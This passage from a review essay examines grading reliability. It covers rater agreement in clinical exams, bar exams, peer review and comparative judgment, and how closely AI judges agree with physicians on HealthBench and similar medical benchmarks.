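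This is better evidence about untrained raters than about rubrics in general, because almost none of the raters had practised with the rubric. They all graded without it first, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of a second reading. Four of its five criteria would also fit almost any essay, which makes it closer to a generic rubric than a domain rubric. Even untrained raters, though, should notice when an essay has no citations.

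The raters' generosity looks like a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression shapes the scores on every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) doubt that uniform grid rubrics, which have matching levels for every criterion, can validly assess complex skills, and they propose changing the layout to reduce the problem. If the halo is strong, scoring ten separate criteria adds little information beyond the rater's general impression.

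*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that several critics of rubrics rely on anecdotes or personal experience.

Clearer rubric wording can help raters agree. *Development of a pain management competency assessment for physiotherapy students* (2025) reports that intraclass correlations between raters rose from 0.66–0.83 to 0.73–0.86 after researchers removed or clarified ambiguous rubric items at three exam stations. Deleting the items that raters dispute is an easy way to raise agreement, but some of those items may have covered something important.

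### Case specificity, and whether tasks or raters cause more error

In the 1970s the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied how physicians reason through cases, looking for a general skill at solving medical problems. They found that a physician's performance on one case only weakly predicted performance on the next, which medical educators call case specificity. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) write that the correlation between scores on different cases is rarely more than 0.1 to 0.3, and that disagreement between raters is a small source of error by comparison.

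If the average correlation between two cases is $r$, the reliability of an average over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If scores on different cases have a correlation of 0.2, an examination needs 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80. It needs 10 cases if the correlation is 0.3 and 36 if it is 0.1. At 15 minutes a case, 16 cases take four hours. In 1990, Cees van der Vleuten and David Swanson reviewed examinations that use standardized patients, people trained to act out a medical case. They also concluded that such examinations have to run for hours, mainly because candidates do well at some stations and badly at others.

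Geoff Norman and colleagues later asked whether the case is the right unit. They analyzed the results of 6,342 students on a written test of clinical decisions that asked several questions about many of its cases. More of the error came from the questions within a case than from the cases themselves. A student might order the right test for a patient with chest pain and then choose the wrong drug for the same patient. The researchers recommended two or three questions per case.

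The choice of task affects scores more for some skills than for others. Lee (2005), in *Dependability of Scores for a New ESL Speaking Test*, analyzed a prototype of the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Each of 261 people did 11 tasks, and each response received two ratings. Real differences between people made up 51% of the variance in scores. The interaction of person and task made up 17%, compared with 48% in the California science assessment. Someone who speaks English well on one topic usually speaks it well on others, but knowing about rocks doesn't help much with questions about electricity.

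Lee then calculated the reliability of other designs.

| Design | Ratings per person | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, rated once | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1 task, rated twice | 2 | 0.62 |
| 2 tasks, each rated once | 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 tasks, each rated once | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5 tasks, each rated twice | 10 | 0.88 |
| 10 tasks, each rated once | 10 | 0.89 |
| 12 tasks, each rated twice | 24 | 0.94 |

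For the same number of ratings, adding tasks improves reliability more than adding raters, but at ten ratings the difference is only 0.01. The largest error component, at 28%, was the residual, which includes raters' inconsistency from one response to the next. Each new task brings a new rating, so it reduces the residual as well as the error due to tasks.

Lee found that the first and second ratings had almost the same average. This is weak evidence that the raters were equally severe, because different people rated different speakers.

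### Checklists and experts' overall ratings in clinical examinations

Objective structured clinical examinations offer the closest human parallel to the choice between a domain rubric and unaided judgment. Candidates move between stations, examining a patient or performing a procedure at each while an examiner watches. The examiner can use a checklist of actions for that station or give a global rating, an overall judgment on a scale. Because the examiner is normally an expert either way, studies comparing the two methods can show what a checklist adds for an expert, but not whether a general-purpose judge could grade well without one.

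Regehr and colleagues compared experts' global ratings with checklist scores in a 1998 study of 53 surgical residents (physicians in specialist training) at eight exam stations. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station. They were also more valid when tested against the residents' level of training and independent evaluations of the operations' outcomes. Having the examiner complete a checklist as well did not improve the global rating.

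In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues pooled results from studies of simulated clinical tasks that had used both checklists and global ratings. Reliability between raters was about the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Reliability between stations was 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global ratings. In *A Checklist Manifesto*, a commentary on the review, Sherbino writes that standardized assessment in medical education improves reliability but can draw attention to superficial features, while trusting experts' overall judgment lets in their biases. In the pooled results, however, checklists improved agreement between raters only slightly.

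The studies behind these averages differ widely. Dankbaar and colleagues found the checklist less reliable in a course on emergency care, while *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) found it more reliable for ultrasound scans of the heart.

| | Emergency care | Heart ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Performances that several raters scored | 22 | 10 |
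| Raters | 8 | 2 |
| Checklist, intraclass correlation | 0.30 for "correct", 0.39 for "timely" | 0.95 |
| Global rating, intraclass correlation | 0.50 | 0.61 |

In the emergency course, Dutch residents treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes. The checklist had 8 to 11 critical decisions, such as recognizing a blocked airway, and the rater marked whether each was correct and on time. Dankbaar and colleagues estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 4 raters using the global scale, 5 using the checklist's timing scores and 13 using its correctness scores. When they talked to the raters afterwards, they found that surgeons, anaesthesiologists and other specialists disagreed about which checklist items were relevant to treating the patient.

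A ceiling effect probably contributed. The 22 videos came from two of the course's four cases, on which examiners had originally given residents 92% and 96% of the checklist points, so there were few differences between residents for the raters to agree on. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general, but one course and two cases are too little evidence for that conclusion.

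In the ultrasound study, 45 physicians scanned the same healthy man. They ranged from interns with four hours of instruction to consultants who had done more than 800 scans, and such a wide spread of skill raises any reliability figure. The checklist was also unusual because raters graded many features of each required image from 1 to 5 instead of ticking boxes. An image that the physician had not recorded scored 0. Using each examination's mean score instead of its total lowered the correlation between raters from 0.95 to 0.66, close to the global rating's 0.61. Dividing every total by the same number would have left the correlation unchanged, so the mean was probably taken over only the images present. If so, much of the near-perfect agreement came from noting which images were missing.

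The type of activity often affects grading reliability more than the format does. *Ready to run the wards?*, a study of new doctors, uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare two raters' scores on four clinical activities.

| Activity | Checklist | Global or scaled rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a patient's history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
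| Inserting an intravenous line | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Neither format is more reliable for every task, and both are far more reliable for inserting a line than for taking a history. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.99 for scrubbing, an even more routine procedure. Raters can see whether someone has put on a glove, but they may disagree about what counts as "asks about the pain". Grading written answers from AI systems involves both sorts of item. Raters can easily check whether a legal answer cites a particular case, but not whether it explains the case adequately.

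Good design can make both checklists and anchored global ratings reliable. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated pediatric emergencies, every rater scored every person on every case. Reliability between raters was above 0.9 for both formats, and most of the variance in scores came from differences between the people being rated and the interaction of person and case.

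### When a checklist misses what an expert notices

High agreement between graders is of little use if their checklist measures the wrong things. In 1999 Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians interview standardized patients. The experienced physicians scored significantly better than the other two groups on the global scale but significantly worse on the checklist.

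The likely explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A beginner asks every question because any of them might matter. An experienced physician forms a diagnosis from two or three telling facts and skips questions whose answers would not change it. The checklist counts those as omissions. It also ignores the order of the questions, so a student who asked all of them in an illogical order would get full credit.

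Participants in *Better Together*, a study of how well raters can apply US standards for intelligence reports, similarly objected that the rubric gave marks for including an element, however weak it was. One felt that it rewarded headings. A long AI answer that mentions every possible diagnosis can gain marks in the same way. Negative weights for harmful or irrelevant content, like those in *PRBench*, reduce this advantage, but only for errors that the rubric's writers anticipated.

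An expert's overall impression can miss things too. One of the four emergency cases in the study by Dankbaar and colleagues was a trauma patient in shock from blood loss. Residents made only 40% of the critical decisions correctly and in time, yet their average global rating was 7.44 out of 10, the same as on a case where the figure was 92%. The checklist for the trauma case may have demanded too much. Or the raters may have made allowances for a hard case, or formed a good impression of residents who missed steps the patient needed. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The course uses only the global rating to decide who passes, so if the checklist was right, the course passed residents who had made serious omissions.

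The two formats hardly measured the same thing in that course. Across all 144 residents, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at only 0.19. The global rating correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item competency scale completed by the same rater, and the nine items were very consistent with one another (0.93 on Cronbach's alpha, a generalization of KR-20). But two raters' scores on the scale's clinical items correlated at only 0.49. A halo effect would produce this pattern, because raters would form different general impressions and each rater's impression would influence their scores on every item.

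A checklist therefore seems safest when the necessary steps are known and visible, and leaving one out is a real fault. It is weakest when good practitioners approach the same task differently, or when part of the skill is knowing what to leave out.

### Bar examinations

Less has been published on grading in law than in medicine, and examiners' procedures are more informative than any single reliability figure. Bar examinations, which license lawyers in the United States, have long combined multiple-choice questions with essays that lawyers mark. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the questions for most states, gives graders an analysis of the legal issues in each essay question, which works much like a domain rubric. Graders also practise on sample answers first, and the organization advises them to grade answers relative to one another instead of against a fixed standard.

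States that use these essays usually scale the marks to the candidates' multiple-choice results, so that severe graders or an unusually hard essay don't lower the pass rate. Scaling corrects the overall level of the marks, but graders can still disagree about which of two answers is better.

California deals with that disagreement by having different graders re-mark the answers of candidates who fall just short of the pass mark, then averaging the two sets of marks. This lets some unlucky candidates pass, but those who just passed, some of them by luck, don't get a second reading. An evaluator who compares an AI judge with one lawyer's raw marks usually has neither the scaling nor the second reading.

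### Reviewers of papers and grant applications

Journals and funders seldom write a rubric for each submission. They ask every reviewer about the same broad qualities, such as originality and soundness, so peer review shows how well scientists agree when they have at most a generic rubric.

In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal peer review that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average correlation between reviewers was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement. With a correlation of 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of averaged ratings, gives three reviewers a combined reliability of 0.61. It would take eight reviewers to reach 0.80.

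Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in 2018. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) using the agency's own procedure. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications. The researchers concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

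That conclusion needs qualifying because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they probably varied little in quality. In 2021 Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed that reliability estimated from such a narrow range can be close to zero even if reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones. Suppose reliability is 0.34 across all applications, and selecting the funded ones cuts the true variance to a tenth. Reliability among the funded ones is then 0.034/(0.034 + 0.66), or 0.05. The study by Pier and colleagues is good evidence that reviewers can't rank the best applications, but it leaves open whether they can distinguish those applications from weaker ones.

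The organizers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, avoided this problem in 2014 by taking 166 papers from the full range of submissions and sending each one to two separate committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of them. Each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Some of the disagreement is intended. An editor may send a paper to a statistician and a biologist because they will notice different flaws, and both can be right. Averaging their scores treats this difference as error. Still, the low figures show that scientific training alone produces little agreement when reviewers have only broad criteria. Here, unlike in the speaking test, raters are a major source of error.

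### Comparative judgment

In comparative judgment, judges choose the better of two pieces of work, without using a rubric or giving marks. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to build a measurement scale from such choices alone, and Alastair Pollitt later promoted the method for school examinations. After many judges have compared many pairs, software finds the quality values that best explain their choices, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models.

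Severity disappears, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can make the same choice. Individual tastes matter less as well, because each piece meets several judges. The usual measure of reliability is called scale separation reliability. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated quality values and $E$ is their average squared error, it is

$$\frac{V - E}{V}$$

so a variance of 2.5 and an error of 0.5 give 0.80.

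San Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 comparative judgment assessments in 2019. Each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Comparing 100 essays 30 times each takes 1,500 decisions, since each decision involves two essays, while marking every essay twice takes 200. Part of the method's high reliability therefore comes from collecting so many judgments, though a comparison can be quicker than a mark.

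Another part of the reliability can come from how the software chooses the pairs. Pollitt's adaptive version pairs pieces with similar estimates so far, because comparing near-equals is more informative than comparing pieces when one is obviously better. Pollitt reported reliabilities above 0.9. In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment simulated adaptive judging and found that it inflates the reliability coefficient, so that even judges who chose at random could produce a value well above zero.

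Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software moves it up the scale and then pairs it mostly with other essays near the top, some of which are also there by luck. It wins about half of these comparisons, so it stays where it is, and it is seldom compared with average essays, which would reveal the mistake. The lucky and unlucky essays stay too far apart, so $V$ is too large, and the formula for $E$ doesn't correct for how the pairs were chosen. Choosing pairs at random avoids the problem. An evaluator can also have two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and then correlate the two scales.

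Even an uninflated coefficient of 0.9 has limits. The scale only ranks the work, so examiners have to include some work of known standard to decide where a pass begins. Judges also usually compare answers to a single question, so case specificity applies in full. The physician who wrote the best answer about chest pain may not write the best one about a rash.

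## Agreement between AI judges and physicians

Much of the evidence on medical AI judges comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. HealthBench grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 physician-written criteria that carry positive or negative points, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The scores therefore depend on whether GPT-4.1 reaches the verdicts a physician would, and Arora and colleagues released a large set of physicians' verdicts to test this.

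### HealthBench's grader test

Each item in the test is a conversation, an AI answer and one criterion, which a judge marks either "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 29,511 items and 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. About 94% of the items have exactly two verdicts. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

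The grader test covers only 34 criteria, which Arora and colleagues call consensus criteria. They apply to many conversations and cover behaviors such as making emergency referrals, asking for missing context and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. But most HealthBench criteria were each written by physicians for a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the medical summaries in Google's search results, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. The grader test includes no criteria of this kind, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 checks, for example, whether an answer gives the correct dose of a particular drug.

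GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709, calculated against each physician's verdict separately rather than against a majority verdict. A judge that always answered "met" would score 0.44.

Macro F1 has a simple relation to kappa if both graders answer "met" equally often. With $p$ for the share of "met" verdicts and $d$ for the share of items on which the graders disagree,

$$\text{macro F1} = 1 - \frac{d}{4p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

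so kappa is twice the macro F1, minus 1. GPT-4.1's 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, which is much less impressive than it first looks.

Physicians agree with one another no more than AI judges agree with them. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build clinical language models, scored each physician against the others who had graded the same item and got 0.672. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement varied across HealthBench's themes, with macro F1 ranging from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians and from 0.57 to 0.71 between the AI judge and physicians.

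GPT-4.1's overall score is slightly above the top of its own range, probably because of pooling. Answers meet some criteria nearly always and others much less often. A judge that reproduces this difference gets a higher pooled score, even if it is poor at telling good answers from bad ones on any single criterion.

### Other judges on the same test

Researchers have since run several other models through the test. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, tried open models from two Chinese developers, and *MeditronFO* added Google's Gemma-4-31B. The repeat run of GPT-4.1 comes from *Does the Citation Matter?*

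| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original result | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1, repeated on 3,000 items in 2026 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.681 |
| Physicians, against one another | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 |

By this measure, a model small enough to run on a single server grades about as well as GPT-4.1, and all of these models grade at least as well as the physicians.

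The benchmark scores they produce are much further apart. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer the questions in HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, and graded the answers with three judges. The score was 0.147 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 0.250 with Kimi-K2-Instruct and 0.288 when Qwen3-32B graded itself. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the weaker graders' mistakes, which can raise a score even if they aren't biased in either direction. If an answer meets 15% of the criteria, a judge that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong will reject a few criteria the answer meets and accept many more that it doesn't, raising the measured figure to 22%. Qwen3-32B may also have favored its own answers.

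*MeditronFO* found that the gap between its grader's scores and those OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader varied with the type of criterion, so a fixed correction for each judge would not make their scores comparable. The paper therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows where judges make errors. Ren tested five candidate judges on 6,853 HealthBench items with physicians' labels, to choose one for evaluating a medical assistant he was building for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The figures below are for items on which the physicians agreed, and the last column is calculated from the others.

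| Judge | Overall agreement | Accepted when physicians said "met" | Rejected when physicians said "not met" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

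GPT-5, the most capable general model of the five, agreed with physicians less often than a rule that accepts everything. But it caught 82% of the failures that physicians agreed on, while Llama-4 Maverick, which had the highest overall agreement, missed more than half of them. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b tie for the highest plain average of the acceptance and rejection columns, at 76%. Which judge is best therefore depends on whether it is worse to fail a good answer or to pass a bad one. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its share of "met" verdicts was only 3.8 points below the physicians' (GPT-5's was almost 19 points below) and partly because anyone can rerun an open model.

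### What one physician's verdict is worth

If physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the items, a judge can lose points for disagreeing with a physician who was wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find the source of the disagreement by splitting up the variation in HealthBench's verdicts. Their model describes each verdict using an average level, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a residual.

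| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

The physician component is small, so few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as physicians' inconsistent reactions to particular cases and conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural".

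This reading overstates the disagreement, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose a criterion requires emergency referral, and one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance while another doesn't. Every physician marks the first answer "met" and the second "not met". They agree completely, but the difference between the answers goes into the residual, since neither the physician nor the criterion explains it. The 81.8% therefore mixes real differences between answers with disagreement about the same answer.

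Other figures in the paper allow a rough separation, although Borgohain and Mariathas don't attempt one. They estimate that two physicians disagree about the same item 22% of the time. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is 0.22. The average squared difference between two independent verdicts on one item is twice the variance within the item. That variance is therefore 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. The remaining 0.07 reflects real differences between items, and the reliability of one physician's verdict is

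$$\frac{0.07}{0.18} \approx 0.4$$

On this estimate, about 23 percentage points of the residual are real differences between answers and 58 are disagreement and inconsistency. Disagreement is still the largest part, but it is well below 82%.

Some of the 0.07 comes from differences between the criteria, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. An evaluator comparing two answers on the same criterion can't count that part as signal, so the reliability of one verdict falls to 0.28. Adding physicians raises reliability in either case.

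| Physicians per item | Reliability across all items | Reliability for answers on one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

A panel of five physicians would be a reasonable standard for checking an AI judge, but the usual one or two are too few. This projection treats the verdict that physicians would reach on average as correct, and nobody can check the projection directly on HealthBench because so few items have more than two verdicts.

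Disagreement among physicians also affects the claim that GPT-4.1 grades as well as a physician. Even an ideal judge that always gave the verdict most physicians would give would disagree with a single physician on between 11% and 22% of the items. The figure would be near 22% if physicians split evenly on the contested items, and near 11% if only a small minority dissented from each verdict. GPT-4.1's macro F1 implies disagreement on about 21%. GPT-4.1 could therefore be close to the best possible judge or far below it, and two verdicts per item are too few to tell which.

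Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Physicians' specialties explained almost none of it, and removing the verdicts of the seven most erratic physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Physicians disagreed on 28% of the items when the uncertainty was reducible, for example because the user had left out a relevant fact or asked an ambiguous question. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%).

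That result is useful to benchmark writers because they can add missing facts to a conversation, even though they can't settle an open medical question. Adding those facts would not remove most of the disagreement, though, since the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

### Judges with rubrics for particular questions

Unlike HealthBench's grader test, several newer benchmarks test judges on criteria that experts wrote or adapted for particular questions. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from patients and families who contacted a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows, physicians training in cancer care, wrote a rubric for each question, with some help from AI models in editing and merging their drafts. GPT-5 and two fellows graded answers to 40 of the questions on 424 criteria. GPT-5's average kappa with the fellows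 was 0.528, and the two fellows' kappa with each other was 0.518.

The same study reports F1 scores of 0.838 for GPT-5 and 0.855 for the fellows. These aren't comparable with HealthBench's macro F1 of 0.709. They can't be macro F1, because a macro F1 of 0.855 would normally mean a kappa of about 0.71. They are probably the F1 for "met" alone, which is high whenever most criteria are met. By the conversion above, a kappa of 0.528 corresponds to a macro F1 of 0.76, so GPT-5 and the fellows both did somewhat better here than judges do on HealthBench.

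This is one of the more direct tests of whether a general model can apply a domain rubric in place of an expert, and GPT-5 applied the rubric as consistently as another oncology fellow would have. However, the figure for human agreement comes from only two fellows, and a different pair could easily have agreed more or less.

The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared AI judges with two groups of physicians. The physicians' average macro F1 with each other was 0.772. GPT-5.1, prompted to grade strictly, scored 0.759. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.777 before it was trained for the grading task and 0.826 afterward. The gain suggests that general judges disagree with physicians partly because they interpret the standard for "met" differently, which examples can teach. Agreement between physicians also ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which AI system's answers they were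 grading, so a judge tested on one system's answers may look better or worse on another's.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI second opinions on difficult diagnoses, also adjusted its judge to physicians. It used their ratings of 110 cases for the adjustment and kept 190 other cases for the evaluation.

The comparison with physicians most favorable to AI judges comes from a Japanese version of HealthBench, but it is uneven because the judges were scored against a final set of settled verdicts and the physicians against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians graded an AI answer to each conversation, and a physician-led group settled their disagreements to produce the final set of 997 verdicts. Nine judge setups, built on models that included Claude Opus 5.5,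 GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had macro F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851 against that set. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, and Hisada and colleagues report that every judge exceeded this level of agreement.

The comparison favors the judges, because they were scored against the settled verdicts, while each physician was scored against one other physician, who also made mistakes. The two physicians disagreed on about 24% of the items they had both graded. A settled verdict has to side with one of them, so if the group left the agreed verdicts alone, each physician matched the final set on about 88% of these items on average. The best judge's score corresponds to roughly 85%. This second comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the final set. Neither comparison can settle whether the judges grade better than a physician.

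In Hisada and colleagues' test, the best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the worst was GPT-6.1-Sol. Together with GPT-5's strictness in Ren's test, this suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily grade more like a physician. A more capable model might disagree with physicians partly because it notices failures that a hurried physician overlooks, but the agreement figures can't separate this from a tendency to read the criteria too literally.

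*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items about tasks that involve a doctor, a patient and a health record. This figure is hard to compare with the others because all the answers came from one AI system, the annotators were not necessarily physicians, and the figure is not corrected for chance.

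### The record across medical tasks

Two reviews from 2026 collect results from a wider range of medical work. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks and 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured ones. For complex reasoning, they give a range of 0.47 to 0.71 in one place and 0.47 to 0.90 in another. These ranges combine percent agreement, correlations and other measures, so the exact figures mean little, but the ranking of the tasks is plausible. A judge can check whether a discharge summary lists the patient's drugs by reading the text, while deciding whether a diagnosis was reasonable takes medical knowledge, and physicians disagree about it more.

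The other review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies and keeps the measures apart.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The median kappa of 0.78 is almost twice what GPT-4.1 achieved on HealthBench, partly because the ten studies include narrow tasks, such as checking the quality of medical images, where GPT-4o had the highest kappa. Selective reporting may also explain some of the gap, since few of the 134 studies contribute a kappa and researchers whose judge did badly have less reason to publish one.

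AI judges again agreed more with experts on tasks with definite answers. In one study, judges compared 13,290 statements from hospital narratives with the patients' records and agreed with experts on 89% of them. In a study of mental health counselling, agreement on quality was 73%. In another counselling study, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.48. High agreement can also fall when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

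An AI judge's measured agreement with physicians can depend as much on the standard of comparison as on the judge. In a 2025 study of medical summaries by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, which the review cites, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is an easy standard, because when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer meets it. If three experts and a judge all answered such questions by tossing coins, the judge would match at least one expert 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time. The judge in the study wasn't necessarily guessing, since its questions may have had more than two possible answers. But 83% agreement with at least one expert is compatible with very poor judgment, and a reader who saw only that figure would probably think the judge was good.

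Studies of the same task can also reach opposite conclusions. Croxford and colleagues (2025) had AI judges rate summaries of patients' records using PDSQI-9, an instrument for assessing clinical documentation, and found strong agreement with human evaluators. Bokov and colleagues note that some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, achieved this high agreement. Vasilev and colleagues also studied summaries of patient records, but their judges were poor at detecting invented facts, redundancy, incoherence and bad grammar. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that the judges sometimes tracked the experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore did. BERTScore measures how similar a text is to a reference text and cannot judge whether a medical statement is true.

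According to the same review, Williams and colleagues found that AI judges performed worse and cost more in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English.

MedHELM, a broad set of medical tests, compared ratings by 49 clinicians from 14 specialties with those of a jury of several language models. Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. MedHELM is often cited as evidence that AI judges are as good as clinicians, and these figures favor the jury, but both are low. If less than half of the variation in clinicians' ratings reflects real differences between answers, the jury achieves little by agreeing with clinicians slightly more than they agree with one another.

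Borgohain and Mariathas contrast MedHELM's 0.43 with the 2.4% they found for physicians in HealthBench, and suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no verdicts hide some of the structure. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 2.4% is the share of variation that comes from differences between physicians, where lower is better. MedHELM's figure is comparable to the reliability of a single HealthBench verdict, roughly estimated above at 0.39, so the two sets of medical experts were about equally consistent.

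Nearly all of this evidence is about general judges. In the review by Li and colleagues, 43 of the 49 studies used judges without medical specialization, and one of the other six only prompted the model to act as an expert. In the larger review, 10 of 134 studies fine-tuned a judge. We therefore mostly don't know whether medical training would make judges more reliable. The few results on training include a gain in *ClinConsensus*, but that judge was trained in grading rather than medicine.

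### Faulty criteria, unlisted errors and shared mistakes

An AI judge and a physician can agree perfectly on whether answers meet a criterion even when the criterion is wrong. Hisada and colleagues graded answers in Japanese with a plain translation of HealthBench's rubrics. For a conversation about chest pain that came from Brazil, a criterion worth 9 points required a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 answers gave one, but 48 met the criterion after the researchers changed it to ask for Japan's number, 119. The judge had applied the original criterion correctly, and any physician who followed its wording would have agreed with the judge.

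The original rubrics also contained errors unrelated to translation. One awarded 7 points for advising a patient to stop a drug and deducted 10 points for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria without reconciling them. Another deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions. According to Hisada and colleagues, more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark.

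Measuring agreement on each criterion also misses mistakes that no criterion mentions. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted clinical errors in AI answers and found that scores on physicians' rubrics often stayed the same. In one example, the score didn't change after a dose was increased a hundredfold.

Li and colleagues worry about another kind of error, which they call "shared ignorance". If the judge and the system it grades learned from similar data, they may have the same gaps, and the judge will pass mistakes that it would make itself. GPT models served as judges in 36 of their 49 studies and were the only judges in 27. Li and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures can't detect the problem, which is true of agreement between AI models but too strong for agreement with physicians, who will reject a statement they recognize as false even if the judge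 accepts it. But few physicians take part. Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts, and the median in the other 36 was three. Three generalists may well miss an error about a rare disease that the judge and the system it grades also miss.

Agreement studies are also poor evidence on whether a judge needs a domain rubric, because nearly all of them give the judge criteria of some kind. In HealthBench and *PanCanBench*, physicians decided beforehand what a good answer should contain, so the judge's success is evidence that a general model can apply a domain rubric. Other studies give the judge a generic rubric and leave the medical standard to the model. The low correlation for counselling comes from one of these studies, which used five broad dimensions of safety. But counselling is harder to grade than a discharge summary under any rubric, so comparing results across tasks can't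 show how much of the difference in agreement is due to the criteria.

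## Agreement between AI judges and experts in law and science

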